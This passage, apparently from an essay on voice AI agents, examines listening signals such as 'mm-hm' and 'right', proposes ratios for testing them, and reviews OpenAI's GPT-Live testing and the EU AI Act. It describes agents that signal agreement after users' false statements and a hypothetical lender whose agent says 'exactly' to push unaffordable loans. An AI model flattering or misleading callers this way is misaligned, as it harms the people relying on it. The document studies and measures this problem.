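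If an agent asks for a yes at every step, customers will start saying it without listening. Explicit confirmation works best for the few acts that spend money, reveal private information or are difficult to reverse. Everyone also has to be able to give it. According to Weinberg and colleagues, most people who use speech devices produce 12 to 18 words a minute, so saying "Yes, charge fifteen dollars a month" could take them 20 to 30 seconds. An agent that gives up after a few seconds of silence would exclude them. It should wait longer and also accept a key press or a text message.

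Requiring an explicit yes is better than letting a company treat a customer's murmur as consent to a charge. A consumer advocate might still object that the yes mainly protects the company, which gains a recording to use against the customer. This objection has some merit, since even a clear yes doesn't prove that she was well informed.

### Letting users turn the signals down

Some users of Gedeus and colleagues' avatar liked its "mhm" and others didn't, so no single rate will suit everyone.

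Developers already have the controls they need. Züfle and colleagues' threshold sets how often a model responds, and OpenAI suggests wording for policies that range from no backchannels to "very frequent, varied" ones. OpenAI says ChatGPT will stay quiet and listen if users ask it to, but they have to think of asking. On a company's telephone line, the company chooses the policy, and most callers won't know there is one. The agent could offer the choice once, early in a long call ("I can just listen quietly if you prefer"), though this would make the opening slightly odd.

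A setting like this could also make matters worse, because the users who most enjoy hearing "exactly" may be the ones it misleads most, and they would turn the setting up. The setting should therefore change how often the agent responds without relaxing the limits on agreeing with doubtful claims.

### Silence can mislead too

The best argument against this restraint is that a listener who gives no signals also creates false impressions, as people who use speech devices know. Tobias Weinberg, the 2025 study's lead author, types on his phone to talk. People who don't know him may think he isn't listening while he types, so he raises his eyebrows and exaggerates his expressions to show that he is.

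Others in the workshop had similar trouble. One woman thought she was showing that she needed time to think while the facilitator explained something, but the facilitator missed it, and she had to type "I'm thinking, I don't understand the question". When she talked with another device user, both often looked down at their screens. She asked what kind of jewellery the other woman made and had to play the question again, because the other woman had been composing a message and hadn't noticed it. Weinberg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people judged device users less capable or less engaged when their replies lagged behind the conversation.

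Their exploratory study of four device users and four speech therapists from one metropolitan area can't show how often such misreadings happen. The people in it were also paying attention, whereas a silent voice agent may have lost the connection. Still, its argument that listeners send a message even when they give no signal is convincing. Some users of Cho and colleagues' silent Alexa felt the lack of listening signals, and Bavelas and colleagues' storytellers faltered when distracted listeners gave them few specific reactions.

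This argument counts against removing backchannels but not much against choosing them carefully, because "mm-hm" reassures a speaker that someone is there just as "exactly" does. One therapist described a client who constantly presses a button that says "I'm listening" so that others know he is there, and nobody could take it as agreement. A voice agent could use the same phrase when a caller asks "Hello?" after a silence. It could also vary how often it backchannels during a call. In the workshop, one partner said "yeah", "gotcha" and "okay" often while he was getting used to a man's speech, then less as the conversation went on.

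Differences between languages are a harder problem. A developer can't just translate a list of safe words, because Japanese "hai" and British "no" can both signal only that someone is listening. The norms have to apply to what a signal does in a particular community, which native speakers have to judge. Weinberg and colleagues add that communities of device users develop their own conventions, and warn designers against imposing mainstream habits on them.

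### Four measurements

Developers could check whether an agent follows these norms by calculating a few ratios from recorded or simulated calls.

| Measurement | Number of cases | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, calculated separately for false and true statements | Statements after which the agent gives an agreement token | All statements of that kind |
| Follow-through, calculated separately for each token | Uses of the token that fit what the agent says next on the subject | Uses of the token after which the agent says anything on the subject |
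| Timely correction | Needed corrections that the agent makes in time | All needed corrections |
| False authorisation | User backchannels that the system treats as permission | All user backchannels that gave no permission |

To measure agreement, testers could write pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false, such as "The penalty is three months' interest" and "The penalty is six months' interest". For example, an agent might hear 200 true statements and 200 false ones, and say "right" or "exactly" after 60 of the true ones and 54 of the false ones.

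Agreement after true statements = 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

Agreement after false statements = 54 ÷ 200 = 27%

This agent's "right" is very weak evidence that a statement is true. It raises the odds by a factor of only 30 ÷ 27, so a caller who was 50 per cent sure of her figure should become about 53 per cent sure after hearing it. If she assumes that the agent is twice as likely to agree with a true statement as with a false one, she will instead become 67 per cent sure. A second agent that agreed with 5 per cent of the true statements and 1 per cent of the false ones would mislead far fewer people. Testers need to report both rates, because the rate for false statements shows how often the agent misleads people, and comparing the two shows how strong its agreement is as evidence.

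The follow-through ratio adapts the one Dong and colleagues use. Testers would calculate it separately for each token, so that "right" and "mm-hm" no longer count as the same signal, and would leave out cases in which the agent says nothing more on the subject.

The correction ratio would show whether a model had raised its follow-through score by sticking to a mistaken "right". Testers would have to set a deadline for the correction in each case, such as before the man with the bleach pours or before the bank customer authorises the withdrawal. They should also count unnecessary interruptions, because an agent that interrupted everyone would otherwise score very well.

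False authorisation has a similar loophole, because a system that never acts can't act without permission. Testers should therefore also report the share of clear yeses that the system ignored. They also need large samples. A system that makes no mistakes on 300 backchannels could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 backchannels without a mistake.

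People have to judge what each sound conveyed, at least for a sample. Dong and colleagues had 20 annotators check a tenth of their cases, and the majority view matched the benchmark's action label 97.9 per cent of the time. Agreement on whether a given "yeah" meant "go on" or "that's true" would probably be lower. Annotators should hear the recording, because tone matters, and shouldn't know whether the statement was true. All four ratios measure the agent's behaviour, so a developer would also need to ask callers whether they thought it had agreed with them.

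### What developers test and advise now

OpenAI has published nothing like these ratios for GPT-Live. The safety tests it lists for the launch cover self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content. In its system card, OpenAI describes no test of sycophancy or of how users interpret the model's backchannels. Its red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, also looked at scams and manipulation, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they considered listening signals.

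The most closely related result is for emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88 (higher is better), a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI built this test from difficult cases that the older system was not yet handling ideally, so 0.82 doesn't mean that GPT-Live-1 goes wrong in 18 per cent of ordinary conversations. The comparison also can't show whether backchannels make people more attached, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

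The method may also suit backchannels poorly. For the tests based on real users' recordings, OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that response. This should detect a flattering answer, but it could easily miss an "exactly" that the model says in the middle of the user's sentence. The benchmarks that OpenAI published when it opened GPT-Live-1 to developers do include backchannels, but as part of turn-taking.

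OpenAI's Model Spec contains principles that seem to cover misleading signals. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that says "got it" when it hasn't understood would fall short of this standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. An August update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

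It is less clear whether OpenAI applies these principles to listening signals that last half a second. In its summary of the October changes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI doesn't mention listening signals but says it has retired most of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI described the style section in an earlier version of the Spec as covering voice conversations as well as formatting. Developers who treat "right" and "mm-hm" as a matter of style may therefore now find less guidance on them.

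Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. A useful hard case would be an audibly upset user who is halfway through a false claim, where being warm and being honest would require different sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also released an update to make GPT-6 in ChatGPT's Chat mode less flattering for some users. The release note doesn't mention GPT-Live. For its earlier voice models, OpenAI gives developers a sample tone that is "warm, concise, confident, never fawning". An agent could follow that description and still say "right" after every mistake a user makes, because a quiet "right" doesn't sound fawning.

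### The EU AI Act

European law is stricter about manipulation than any developer's guidance, but it is hard to violate. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

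A stray "right" from the bank's assistant would almost certainly not qualify, because it isn't purposeful and the customer stands to lose only about $25. The case would be stronger against a lender that tested several versions of its agent, found that saying "exactly" after borrowers' mistakes sold more unaffordable loans, and kept that version. Under the Act's recitals, the lender needn't have intended to cause significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that the signals changed what borrowers decided, and no published experiment on voice agents has shown such an effect.

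The Act's disclosure rules are easier to apply but don't go as far. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems that talk with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The bank customer already knew that, but she misunderstood what the machine's "mm-hm" meant, which the Act doesn't require anyone to explain. Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. OpenAI began watermarking supported GPT-Live audio on 31 July 2026, which helps to identify a recording later but doesn't help a caller judge whether the agent has followed her.

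Article 50 also requires a company that uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, which could affect how agents choose their backchannels. The Act defines these systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. A company might therefore have to inform a caller if its agent says "oh no" after detecting distress in her voice, but probably not if the agent chooses the response from a transcript.
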